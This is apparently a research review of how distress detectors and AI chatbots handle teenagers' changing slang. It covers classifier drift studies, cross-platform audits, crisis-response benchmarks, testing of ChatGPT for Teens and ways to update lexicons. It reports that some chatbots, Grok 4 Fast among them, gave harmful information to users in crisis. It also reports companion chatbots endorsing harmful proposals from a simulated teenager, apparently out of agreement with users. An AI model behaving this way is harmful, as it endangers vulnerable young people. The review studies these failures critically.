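The oldest classifier scored 0.69 on the newest tweets and a newly trained one scored 0.68, so by this comparison the old classifier had not aged. The classifiers from the three periods also gave fairly similar weights to the same words, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.52.

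The newer classifiers lost accuracy when Harrigian and Dredze applied them to the oldest tweets, scoring 0.65 or 0.66 where the original scored 0.71. Newer training text is therefore not always better. It may be closer to the language the detector will be used on, but here its labels were based on an announcement made years earlier.

To see how far those labels were out of date, one of the researchers read up to 30 tweets per user from each period, choosing the ones that had pushed the classifier most strongly towards "depressed". In the depression group, 76% of users showed at least some evidence of depression in 2012–2015, 45% in 2015–2018 and 39% in 2018–2021. Among the controls, 15 of 83 showed such evidence in the first period and 5 of 40 in the last.

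These judgements are rough. One person made nearly all of them, and two outside annotators who checked a sample agreed only fairly to moderately (0.44 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A person may also be depressed without tweeting about it. Still, the fall from 76% to 39% is too large to be explained entirely by careless reading.

That makes the steady AUC puzzling. If the classifier could recognise only users who currently showed signs of depression, its AUC would have fallen from 0.71, when 76% of the depression group showed signs, to about 0.61, when 39% did. This assumes that the others in the group looked just like the controls. The actual AUC for the last period was 0.68.

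Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise traits other than depression. The depression group included disproportionately many fans of Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, whose accounts entered the dataset because they discussed the mental health of young celebrities. Members of the group also quarrelled more openly with other users and wrote more about sex, drugs and family conflict. Such habits can last for years after a depression lifts. A classifier that had learned to recognise people who share a lot online would therefore hold its score very well over time, but it would be of little use for noticing that one of them was in trouble this week.

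A more innocent explanation for some of the stability is that the classifier may have picked up signs of depression that the annotator missed. The classifier had 250 tweets to work with and the annotator had only thirty. Depression can also show in ways that a reader doesn't notice, such as more frequent use of "I" and "me".

Either way, the study is weak evidence that detectors of teenage distress will age as slowly. It followed the same users as they grew older, so it didn't test the vocabulary of each new set of 16-year-olds. It also added up the evidence from 250 tweets, so a few outdated words would make little difference to a user's score. A detector judging a single message containing one new word has no other evidence to use. Because the researchers removed the tweets with mental health keywords, the results can't show whether words such as "depressed" had become weaker evidence.

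### Depression trends during the pandemic

Drift can also distort measured trends. Researchers sometimes train a classifier on older posts, run it on newer ones, and read any change in its output as a change in how many people are depressed. If words changed meaning in the meantime, the classifier's output may have changed for that reason instead.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a severe test for detectors because it changed everyday vocabulary within weeks. For example, someone who wrote "day five of isolation" in 2020 had probably tested positive for the virus, whereas someone who wrote it in 2018 was probably lonely. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) measures such changes on Twitter by comparing numerical representations of words from different periods, much as Keidar and colleagues did for slang.

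Harrigian and Dredze applied the same idea to detectors in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022). They estimated changes in depression during the pandemic using classifiers with different vocabularies, some of which left out words whose meaning had shifted. A small number of these words was enough to change the estimates significantly. In some comparisons, depression appeared to rise with one vocabulary and fall with another.

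This is good evidence that a few words can determine a study's result. It doesn't show which of the estimates was right, since nobody had interviewed these users month by month. Harrigian and Dredze also found that measuring shifts in meaning could identify in advance the words likely to cause problems, and that classifiers that excluded those words generalised better to new data.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this finding seems at odds with the stable results from *Then and Now*. AUC depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks people. If "isolation" raises everyone's score by the same amount in 2020, the order and the AUC stay the same, but many more people score above the threshold. A school that acts on every score above 0.8 would then get far more flags.

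### Steady scores and steady accuracy

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat these tests with newer language models and labels from each period. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (Gulino and Petrucci, 2026) comes close. The researchers prompted Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to mark eight emotions in Reddit posts without giving it any labelled examples.

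Gulino and Petrucci tested the model on a fifth of about 6,000 human-labelled posts. The largest version had a micro-F1 of 0.75, a measure that counts every label equally, compared with 0.80 for the best classifier trained specifically for the task. They then ran the model on 469,692 posts from four mental health forums, dating from January 2024 to May 2025. They combined the emotions into a severity score, with three points for suicide intent, two each for hopelessness and worthlessness, and one for each of the other five.

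The average score in each forum hardly changed from month to month, apart from a moderate rise in early 2025. Gulino and Petrucci consider this stability desirable in a monitoring system because it suggests that the model isn't reacting to passing noise. They also argue that language models handle changing language better than classifiers trained on a fixed set of labelled posts.

That may well be true, but steady scores can't establish it. Suppose 10% of posts express suicidal thoughts and the model catches 90% of them, so it correctly flags 9% of all posts. A year later, 12% of posts express such thoughts and the model catches only 75% of them, so it still correctly flags 9%. The graph is flat even though such posts have become more common and the model has become worse at catching them. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed people to label a sample of posts from each month.

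The forums also keep the scores steady, because someone who posts in a forum called "depression" has already announced the subject and usually explains it at some length to strangers who want to help. New slang matters less there than in a group chat. The rise in early 2025 is as ambiguous as the flat stretch before it. People may have felt worse, different people may have joined, or the wording may have changed to something the model scores higher.

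### What happens on another platform

Researchers have tested detectors across platforms more often than across years. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression classifiers on data from one platform and applied them to another. They found that the classifiers performed substantially worse on the new platform, and that unreliable patterns in the datasets could lead researchers to overestimate how well the classifiers worked. The study's code repository lists five datasets, two from Twitter and three from Reddit. In later slides, Harrigian and Dredze also cite the study as evidence that performance varies over time.

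Pall and Yadav (2026) found a much larger drop in their audit, *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*. They fine-tuned four BERT-type language models on 35,556 posts labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The models had an AUC of about 0.98 on other posts from the same collection. Pall and Yadav then tested them on 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets.

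One of the four had already trained on the Reddit test material, so its Reddit score isn't a fair test. The results for the other three were:

| Model | Same collection | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 0.603 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 0.611 |

Pall and Yadav report these as falls of 30% to 40%, which somewhat understates the drop because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. BERT's advantage over guessing shrank from 0.484 to 0.145 on Reddit and 0.096 on Twitter, losses of 70% and 80%. Its recall for depression was 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on its home collection.

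The models were also badly overconfident. Pall and Yadav measured the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right, and found a gap of about 6 percentage points on the home collection, about 20 on Reddit and at least 50 on Twitter. A standard correction, which makes all the probabilities less extreme, removed most of the gap but left the AUC almost unchanged, so the models were still nearly as bad at telling who was depressed.

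Part of this loss came from a change in labels rather than the change of platform. The training posts had mental health labels, while the Reddit comments and tweets had emotion labels that Pall and Yadav converted, counting sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. A comment expressing sadness about a film's ending would therefore count as depression, and a model that classified it as normal would be marked wrong, even though most clinicians would consider that answer right.

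Pall and Yadav argue that the conversion isn't responsible for the drop, because the drop was similar under four different ways of grouping the labels. But all four start from the same emotion labels. Merging anxiety with stress, or putting every condition in one group, could still count a sad film fan as having a condition. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the platform, people would have to relabel the comments and tweets by the original criteria.

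The texts also differed in length and subject. The training posts averaged 118 words and the tweets 19, and the models read only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cut off the end of most training posts. Depression made up 56.6% of the training collection but only 6.6% of the Reddit comments. In a small follow-up, Pall and Yadav trained each model further on a few hundred labelled examples from the new platform, and AUC rose by 0.216 on average. The models may have learned how people write there, or just that the new labels counted sadness as depression.

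*Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* also reports consistently lower scores when depression detectors move to another platform, though the drop is smaller. There is therefore little doubt that scores fall, but the size of the drop probably depends heavily on how similar the labels are.

The audit doesn't measure ageing, because changing platform alters the users, message length and subjects all at once, while a year on the same platform may alter each only slightly. But teenagers also change platforms. If a school's pupils move from public comments to private group chats, its detector will receive shorter messages with more in-jokes and less explanation within a few months, even if hardly any of the slang is new.

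## How well assistants recognise distress in young people's language

Suppose a teenager types "kms, nobody would even notice" to ChatGPT. A good reply draws on three abilities: knowing that "kms" means "kill myself", judging from context whether the teenager means it, and responding in a way that helps. An assistant can have one of these without the others. For example, GPT-4o mini caught most of the text about suicide that adolescents typed on their phones but was poor at telling jokes from sincere statements. An assistant may respond well without knowing the slang, because "nobody would even notice" is worrying whatever "kms" means.

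Most tests score only the reply. If ChatGPT answers a distressed message with revision tips, the tester can't tell whether it failed to recognise an abbreviation in it, took the message for a joke, or recognised the distress and handled it badly. Developers need to know which, because training on newer text might help a model recognise the abbreviation but wouldn't necessarily improve its replies.

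### Knowing the slang

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) ran the most direct test of whether models understand young teenagers' slang in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*. They collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos, and asked 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models to explain what each expression meant, how its meaning varied with context, and how it could be harmful. Mehta was at a middle school in California at the time.

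| Group | Meaning | Context | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models could explain roughly two-thirds of the expressions but recognised well under half of the risks. "Let him cook", for instance, can encourage a skilled player or mock someone who is about to fail. A model may explain the phrase as "let him get on with it" and still miss the mockery. The adults did no better than the models on safety, and parents understood only 31% of expressions less than three months old.

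Young people scored 92% partly because the test measured answers against interpretations that young people had validated. That standard is reasonable for judging meaning, since teenagers decide what their own slang means, but less so for judging harm, because a 12-year-old may not recognise an adult's attempt to groom them.

The groups also worked from different material. The young people saw screenshots and imagined interactions, while the models received each expression by itself, with an instruction to look for safety concerns. The missing context probably lowered the models' scores, but the instruction, which assistants don't get in ordinary conversations, may have raised them. The gap between the young people and the other groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

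These scores are also weak evidence of how well assistants recognise distress, because most of the risks in the study were bullying, exclusion and manipulation. One of the abbreviations is used to tell someone else to kill themselves, which is different from a user disclosing their own suicidal thoughts. Claude's 42% is therefore not an estimate of the share of distressed teenagers it would recognise.

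The models are also old, with GPT-4 dating from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. A fair test of whether today's models keep up with slang would need new expressions each time, because the ones on this list have been public since 2025 and are probably in the newer models' training data.

Research on other kinds of slang suggests that models do better when they see a word in use. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) asked models to define queer slang. They scored lowest when given only the term and higher when also told it was slang or given a sentence containing it, but always below the human benchmark. The scores measured similarity to a reference definition, however, so a correct definition in different words could have lost marks.

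*Far Out* (2026) tested seven small models on Australian and Indian slang. The models were much better at choosing the right word from a list, with average accuracy of up to 80%, than at supplying it themselves. The multiple-choice score is probably more relevant to assistants, which mostly have to understand slang rather than produce it, but choosing from a list is still easier than interpreting a message unaided.

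Large models seem to have been reasonably good at spotting slang for some time, though spotting it is easier than interpreting it. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, without task-specific training, detected slang about as well as BERT-type classifiers trained to do so.

None of these studies tested teenagers' words for distress. They also do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 handle a word that appeared after their training data ends. A model might work out the meaning from the rest of the conversation, probably more easily when the message is long than when it is two words.

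### Recognising a crisis and replying badly

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) tested how models reply to people who may be in crisis. They took 2,046 messages from 12 public mental health datasets and sent each one to five models three times. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". It then rated every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a guide written by a team that included psychologists and people with experience of mental illness.

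The table shows how often replies received the lowest rating:

| Model | Suicidal ideation | Self-harm | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.35% | 1.20% | 0.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0.51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14% | 2.88% | 0.47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19% | 4.80% | 0.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40% | 17.51% | 2.79% |

The last column looks better partly because about 60% of the messages involved no crisis. Grok 4 Fast was by far the worst. It often opened with a brief caution but then gave the harmful information.

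A reply can also be harmless and still not help. About 27% of GPT-4o mini's replies to suicidal messages received middling ratings. Typically it apologised, said it couldn't provide the help the person needed, and suggested a mental health professional. GPT-5 nano's replies were usually warmer and gave details of actual services.

A model can identify a crisis when instructed to look for one, yet miss it when responding to a user. The writer of one message had drafted a farewell letter and wanted a checklist of everything else to do "before I'm gone". GPT-4o mini labelled the message as suicidal ideation when it was sorting messages. When it received the same message as an ordinary request, it wrote a checklist for leaving a job, including an exit interview.

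Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that all five models handled indirect messages poorly. They give examples but no separate failure rate for such messages, so the study can't show how much worse the models did on them than on direct statements.

The labels and ratings are also imperfect. Four human experts who sorted a sample of the messages agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), and GPT-4o mini's agreement with them averaged 0.645. The main check on the ratings of replies was that GPT-4o mini gave similar scores when it rated a reply again, which doesn't establish that the scores were accurate. It did not obviously favour its own replies, which received the lowest average rating of the five models. Some of the messages were synthetic, and the rest came from people of unspecified ages.

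*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) measured recognition and response separately as conversations went on. Forty-three clinicians and trainees played fictional clients talking to OLMo 2 32B, an open model. In each of seven turns, the client disclosed another risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The clinicians then marked whether the reply acknowledged the risk, expressed empathy, recommended help or invited the client to keep talking.

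Across 829 replies, the odds that the model acknowledged the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns, but the estimated chance that it would invite a client to say more about past self-injury fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but it recommended a specific service in only 41% of replies.

Acknowledgement also depended on the subject. On the first turn, the model had an estimated 85% chance of acknowledging past self-injury but only 27% for past suicidal thoughts. These rates come from a single model and five fixed orders of disclosure, so they may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Tests should still score recognition and response separately, because the model became more likely to acknowledge disclosures over the conversation but less likely to invite the user to continue.

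### Simulated teenagers

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 chatbots available in the first half of 2025. Ten were general assistants and 15 were companions, which people use for friendship or romance with an artificial character. One researcher posed as a teenager in three scenarios, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

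| | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply | 25 (83%) | 10 (22%) |
| Recognised the need for further help | 27 (90%) | 18 (40%) |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 22 (73%) | 5 (11%) |

General assistants recognised the need for help in 27 conversations but named a resource in only 22, so in at least five they recognised the need without naming a resource. Companions did the same in at least 13 of the 18 conversations in which they recognised the need. The differences are large enough to make the comparison between the two kinds of chatbot fairly convincing. It's harder to say how good the better chatbots were. Brewster notes in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the study had no human clinicians for comparison. Only a third of the conversations concerned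 suicidal thoughts, and the prompts came from medical teaching cases, not from teenagers' own messages.

In longer conversations, testers can reveal a problem gradually. The company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each lasting 10 to 15 turns, and tested six leading models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness combined, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle risk. All six did worse on eating disorders, which users may present as dieting, discipline or fitness.

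mpathic ran this test itself, and AI developers pay it to help improve how their models behave in such conversations. The company therefore benefits if there are problems left to fix, but it also has reasons not to embarrass its customers. The main finding is believable because others have found much the same. In Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a November 2025 test, chatbots did better on explicit suicide prompts than on scattered warning signs, which the testers called "breadcrumbs". Some focused on possible medical explanations and missed a psychiatric emergency.

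Human role players are slow and expensive. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a language model that plays 100 personas, 90 of whom have some level of suicide risk. Another model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions about whether the assistant noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. Clinicians who rated the same conversations agreed well with one another (0.77 after correcting for chance), and the model's ratings matched theirs about equally well.

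Belli and colleagues used the method on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They report results for each of the five areas instead of an overall score, which makes models harder to rank but shows where each one fails. They also warn against using the detection result alone to measure how accurately a model detects risk.

This method is weak on slang because the simulated user can only use words that the model playing them knows. If that model's training ended in 2025, running more conversations won't produce slang from 2026 unless somebody supplies it. Belli and colleagues varied the personas' age, among other characteristics, and told the model to match its language to the persona. But they acknowledge that simulated users may reflect stereotypes and that there is no agreed standard for judging how realistic a simulated conversation is.

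*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found no study of young people's actual conversations with chatbots. Most tests used single messages that researchers had written without young people in mind. The review also found almost no research on how well consumer chatbots detect suicide risk as a conversation unfolds.

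One study in the review did use a euphemism. A fictional teenage girl said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Zuromski and colleagues suggest that these chatbots didn't recognise that she meant suicide, which may be true of some of them. But the chatbots also endorsed about a third of all the harmful proposals they received, including plainly worded ones such as dropping out of school, so some may have supported the girl's idea simply because they tended to agree with users.

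Researchers have begun to build tests for younger users. YouthSafe combines a safety benchmark with a safeguard model, and *SAFE-Teen* (2026) evaluates chatbots in adolescent mental health conversations. Such benchmarks could correct for the adult wording of earlier tests if young people help write the messages and someone keeps them up to date.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

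On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT earlier that summer and sent the same prompts again after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

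| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any resource (hotline, named type of professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A hotline, for suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Any resource, for suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 88% |

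The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. The share of replies naming a hotline fell more, with the largest drop for depression, from 63% to 3%. But for substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%.

For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered some kind of resource just as often after the launch as before, but named a hotline less often. This suggests that it still recognised the danger but responded differently. Advice to see a doctor may help a teenager in the following days, but it is less useful than a hotline when they need help in the middle of the night.

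The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matched prompts. Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911", became less common, and follow-up questions almost disappeared. Even so, the clinical reviewers judged much of the content sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

ChatGPT also offered resources when the psychiatrists thought none was necessary, including for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who keep seeing such referrals will stop reading them. It is unclear how serious this problem is, because the assessment's definition of "any resource" includes both suicide hotlines and suggestions to see a paediatrician. Suggesting a paediatrician would be a sensible response to a question about concentrating in class,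 but offering a suicide hotline would not.

In another exchange, a tester described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then asked ChatGPT to forget it all and not to tell anyone, adding "I was joking lol". ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but recommended speaking to an adult. A retraction like this may be true, but deleting the record removes evidence that could help ChatGPT interpret the next message.

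This is only one exchange, and Common Sense Media doesn't say how often this happens. The test also doesn't show whether the deletion affected the separate safety summaries that OpenAI uses to carry warning signs from one chat to another.

The before-and-after comparison has other limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences. Common Sense Media did not measure how well its raters agreed, and it ran all its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* states that Common Sense Media's testing arm receives money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, and that it keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no control over the findings.

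### When ChatGPT alerted parents

Common Sense Media used four fictional teenagers in its test with new accounts. One was suicidal, one was self-harming and two had eating disorders. The test produced no parental alerts.

The three-hour wait that OpenAI says is necessary after linking accounts might explain part of this. Alerts for eating disorders also went live only on 10 September, during the test period, so testers' earlier conversations about eating disorders could not have triggered one. Neither explanation would apply to a suicidal or self-harming teenager whose account had been linked for more than three hours.

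The four alerts that arrived came from two older accounts. The account tested before the launch sent 990 prompts and produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The one tested after the launch sent 450 prompts and also produced two, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Alerts may have become faster, but four are too few to be sure. The later two didn't show when the conversation had taken place, and no more followed even though testers kept discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

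These counts do not measure recall. The psychiatrists judged that 541 of the 990 prompts warranted a crisis resource, but these covered 13 conditions, and OpenAI had promised alerts for only a few subjects. One alert might also reasonably cover a whole conversation.

Common Sense Media's explanation that alerts depend mainly on an account's history fits these results, but the accounts also differed in other ways. For example, the new accounts were free, while the ones that produced alerts were paid. Testing the explanation properly would require sending the same explicit disclosure from old and new accounts of the same type, all linked for more than three hours. Including an old account with only homework questions in its history would also be useful, since most teenagers' accounts probably look like this before a first disclosure.

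Faster alerts are possible, as Common Sense Media found when it tested mental health apps designed for teenagers. Explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Such apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and people who choose them expect them to watch for a crisis, so the apps can tolerate more false alarms.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its own figures. It has committed to including evaluations for under-18s in its system cards, the technical documents that developers release with new models. But according to Common Sense Media, it has published no data outsiders could use to check individual features. For alerts, the useful figures would be how many serious disclosures lead to one, how long it takes, and how many alerts are mistaken. A score for the model's replies wouldn't measure any of these, because a separate system may decide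 whether to contact a parent.

### Why these tests can't isolate slang

A message can be hard to interpret because it is indirect or because it contains unfamiliar words. Four examples show the difference:

| | Plain wording | Informal or coded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "I want to kill myself" | "I want to unalive myself" |
| Indirect | "Everyone would be better off without me" | "ngl everyone would be better off w/o me" |

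To measure the effect of slang, researchers would have to compare messages that mean the same thing, with and without slang. Most evaluations instead compare direct messages with indirect ones, or mild problems with severe ones. If an assistant does worse on the indirect messages, that may be because they contain less evidence of distress, which would make a human reader less certain too.

The mpathic benchmark varied how explicit the risk was. Brewster and colleagues varied the emergency, and Belli and colleagues varied the persona's risk, background and willingness to disclose. Some of Common Sense Media's prompts use teenage spelling, such as "n" for "and", but Common Sense Media reports no comparison with the same prompts in standard English. An assistant that failed on a prompt in teenage spelling might have failed on the standard version as well.

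Judd and colleagues came closest to varying only the wording of a disclosure, by having clinicians paraphrase the same statements to the model. But the clinicians wrote as clinicians rather than as teenagers, and each marked the replies to their own messages. If one clinician recorded fewer acknowledgements than another, the reason could be their phrasing or how strictly they marked.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for problems with indirect messages than for problems with slang. For example, the farewell letter sent to GPT-4o mini contained no slang, so a model with perfect knowledge of teenage vocabulary could have made the same mistake. Unfamiliar words may well cause additional failures, but nobody can say how many until researchers send assistants the same disclosures in both plain and teenage wording.

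## Keeping a detector up to date

Developers can update a detector's vocabulary without waiting for that research. They can check regularly whether teenagers' language has changed, find the new expressions, get people to label messages that contain them, update the system, and test it on old and new language together. Researchers have studied all these steps, but mostly for other tasks, such as detecting insults or guessing which political forum a comment came from.

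### Noticing that language has changed

The easiest check is to count the words in new messages that never appeared in the detector's training text. Suppose they made up 1.0% of the words in a school's messages in September and 1.6% by March. The vocabulary has changed, though the cause may only be the name of a new video game.

Developers can also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words and messages. If this month's messages are further from the training messages than last month's were, the language or the subjects have probably changed. Tracking a single word's embedding can reveal some changes in meaning, such as the new sense of "isolation" during the pandemic. There is little evidence on such shifts from mental health text, though Harrigian and Dredze provide some.

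A drop in the model's confidence is another possible signal. If a classifier used to score nearly every message close to 0 or 1 and now scores many around 0.5, it is probably receiving unfamiliar language. But confidence can stay high while accuracy falls sharply, as it did in Pall and Yadav's audit.

*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) tests similar monitoring on classifiers that label posts as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by up to 23.4% on posts about Covid-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election, and the paper reports that its four drift measures worked better than methods based on embeddings. Covid-19 and the election were sudden public events, which are probably easier to notice than gradual change in teenage slang. The researchers also had correct labels for 12,279 posts, so they could confirm that accuracy had fallen.

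Without labels, these signals can all miss a change in meaning. Suppose pupils send "kms" by itself 500 times a month, and 10 of those messages are sincere in September but 50 are in March. The word count, the embedding and the classifier's confidence stay the same because the messages are identical. The steady monthly scores that Gulino and Petrucci reported could hide a change like this too. The signals can also cause false alarms, for instance when a football tournament fills the messages with players' names.

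Someone therefore has to label a sample of recent messages, which is slow because relevant messages are rare. If 0.4% of messages are relevant, reviewers have to read about 25,000 random messages to find 100 relevant ones, which takes about 69 hours at ten seconds per message.

Reviewers can save time by reading a larger share of the messages that contain new words or have fairly high scores. Suppose they read one in ten of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each relevant message they find then counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second, which can make the estimate of recall very unreliable. When relevant messages are rare in the second group, the sample will often contain none of them and recall will look too high, but finding just one adds 1,000 to the estimated number of relevant messages.

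### Finding the new expressions

One way to find new expressions is to start from known words, called seeds, and look for others that people use in similar sentences. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings of two words, a · b is their dot product, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. A value near 1 means the words appear in very similar contexts. With "kill myself" as a seed, a developer would hope to find "kms" and "unalive" near the top of the list.

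In *A Domain-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Approach for Big Social Data Analysis*, Khandelwal, Gaur and colleagues (2024) used this method on mental health text from the pandemic. They extracted phrases from tweets, Reddit posts and news articles, and kept those most similar to an existing lexicon of terms for mental health and drug use. The refreshed lexicon included "coronasomnia", for sleeplessness during the pandemic. A person still has to check such a list, because words with opposite meanings, such as "better" and "worse", also appear in similar sentences.

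Seed words only lead to other words that resemble them. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) describe NEOTRACE, a program that searches for any new word. It collects forms missing from older text and words that people introduce with phrases such as "X is slang for". It ranks these candidates by how closely they resemble known new words, then gives the top 2,000 to a language model with dated examples of their use. In Korean, only 19% of the top 2,000 were new words, but when people checked 200 words that the whole process had accepted, they found that 95.5% were new.

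The researchers also ran NEOTRACE on 152 million English Reddit comments, and it accepted 210 words. In a check of 100 of them, 98% were real words and 87% had emerged since 2015. Words that recent are new by a dictionary's standards, but a detector updated last spring should already cover most of them. The program also missed many known new words. Of the 551 that occurred in the comments, only 42% were among the top 20,000 candidates, and the language model examined only the top 2,000.

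NEOTRACE looks only for new forms, so it would miss a new sense of an old word, such as "clean" for having gone without self-harm. It also ignores anything that appears fewer than five times, which would exclude many words from a single group chat.

Slang dictionaries written by the public cover new senses as well as new forms and include examples, but many of their entries are poor. To test how well language models understand new slang, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SLANG*, started with 7,220 recent entries from Urban Dictionary, where readers vote each definition up or down. The researchers removed 5,463 entries (76%) based on those votes, then another 1,328 for inappropriate content. Removing inappropriate content makes sense for a public benchmark, but a developer who did the same might lose words that a distress detector needs.

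A panel of teenagers can report a word before it reaches any dictionary. The 11- to 14-year-olds in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study understood far more of the expressions than professional moderators did. A panel from one school would mostly know that school's slang, so members should come from several places, and new 13-year-olds should join every year as older members leave. Developers should ask members what words mean but not who uses them, so that members aren't informing on their friends.

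### Choosing and labelling messages

Once developers have candidate expressions, they need labelled messages that contain them. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by using the current model to help choose which messages people read. In the most common version, annotators label the messages with scores closest to the threshold, developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. If "thinking about kms" scores near the threshold, labelling it improves the model more than labelling another "see you at lunch".

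Active learning can fail badly on new slang. If a word for suicide was missing from a detector's training data, the detector may give a message containing it a score of 0.02, and active learning will not select that message for labelling. A developer who can label 500 messages might therefore choose 200 that the detector is uncertain about, 200 that contain newly found expressions, and 100 at random.

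The choice of annotators also affects the labels. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues recruited 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 and gave each 300 texts that adults had labelled harmless. The young people marked 3,298 of these roughly 19,800 texts (17%) as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion.

Some of that disagreement is probably unrelated to age. Each participant read different texts, so each label was one person's judgement, and two adults would also have disagreed about some of them. More than half of the participants were 19 or older, and only five were under 16.

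Still, a detector that matches adults' judgement can match young people's very poorly. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, agreed with the young people's labels only 44% of the time. GPT-4o agreed 61% of the time, and about 68% when given details such as the young person's age and who had made the remark. Fine-tuning another model, GLM-4, on the young people's labels raised its accuracy from 64% to 73%. GPT-4o's false alarms were mostly jokes, opinions and emotional outbursts.

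Participants were more tolerant of friends than of strangers. They might take a remark about how they played a game as a joke from a friend but as an insult from a stranger. Who is speaking may also affect how young people read "kms", but Li and colleagues studied insults and threats, so their results can't show how much young annotators would improve a distress detector.

Young annotators are probably most useful for judging what an expression means and whether it sounds like a joke, while clinicians can better judge severity. Having 14-year-olds read hundreds of suicidal messages would also be unwise. They can explain most expressions from a short, harmless example.

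### Updating the system

There are five main ways to update a detector:

| Method | What developers change | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon revision | The word list | Few or none |
| Periodic retraining | The classifier, using recent labelled messages | Many |
| Continued pretraining | The underlying language model, using recent unlabelled text | None |
| Replay | The training mix, by adding old examples to the new ones | None beyond those for retraining |
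| Retrieval | The information a model receives with each message | None |

Of these, only lexicon revision is directly supported by evidence from mental health text in the studies described here. The youth lexicon that beat GPT-4o mini at spotting text about suicide was an older lexicon with adolescents' slang added. Khandelwal and colleagues used their updated lexicon to adjust the embeddings of tweets, so that new words related to depression moved closer to established ones. Their best depression classifier had an F1 of 93.6% with this adjustment, and its F1 was 28% lower without it.

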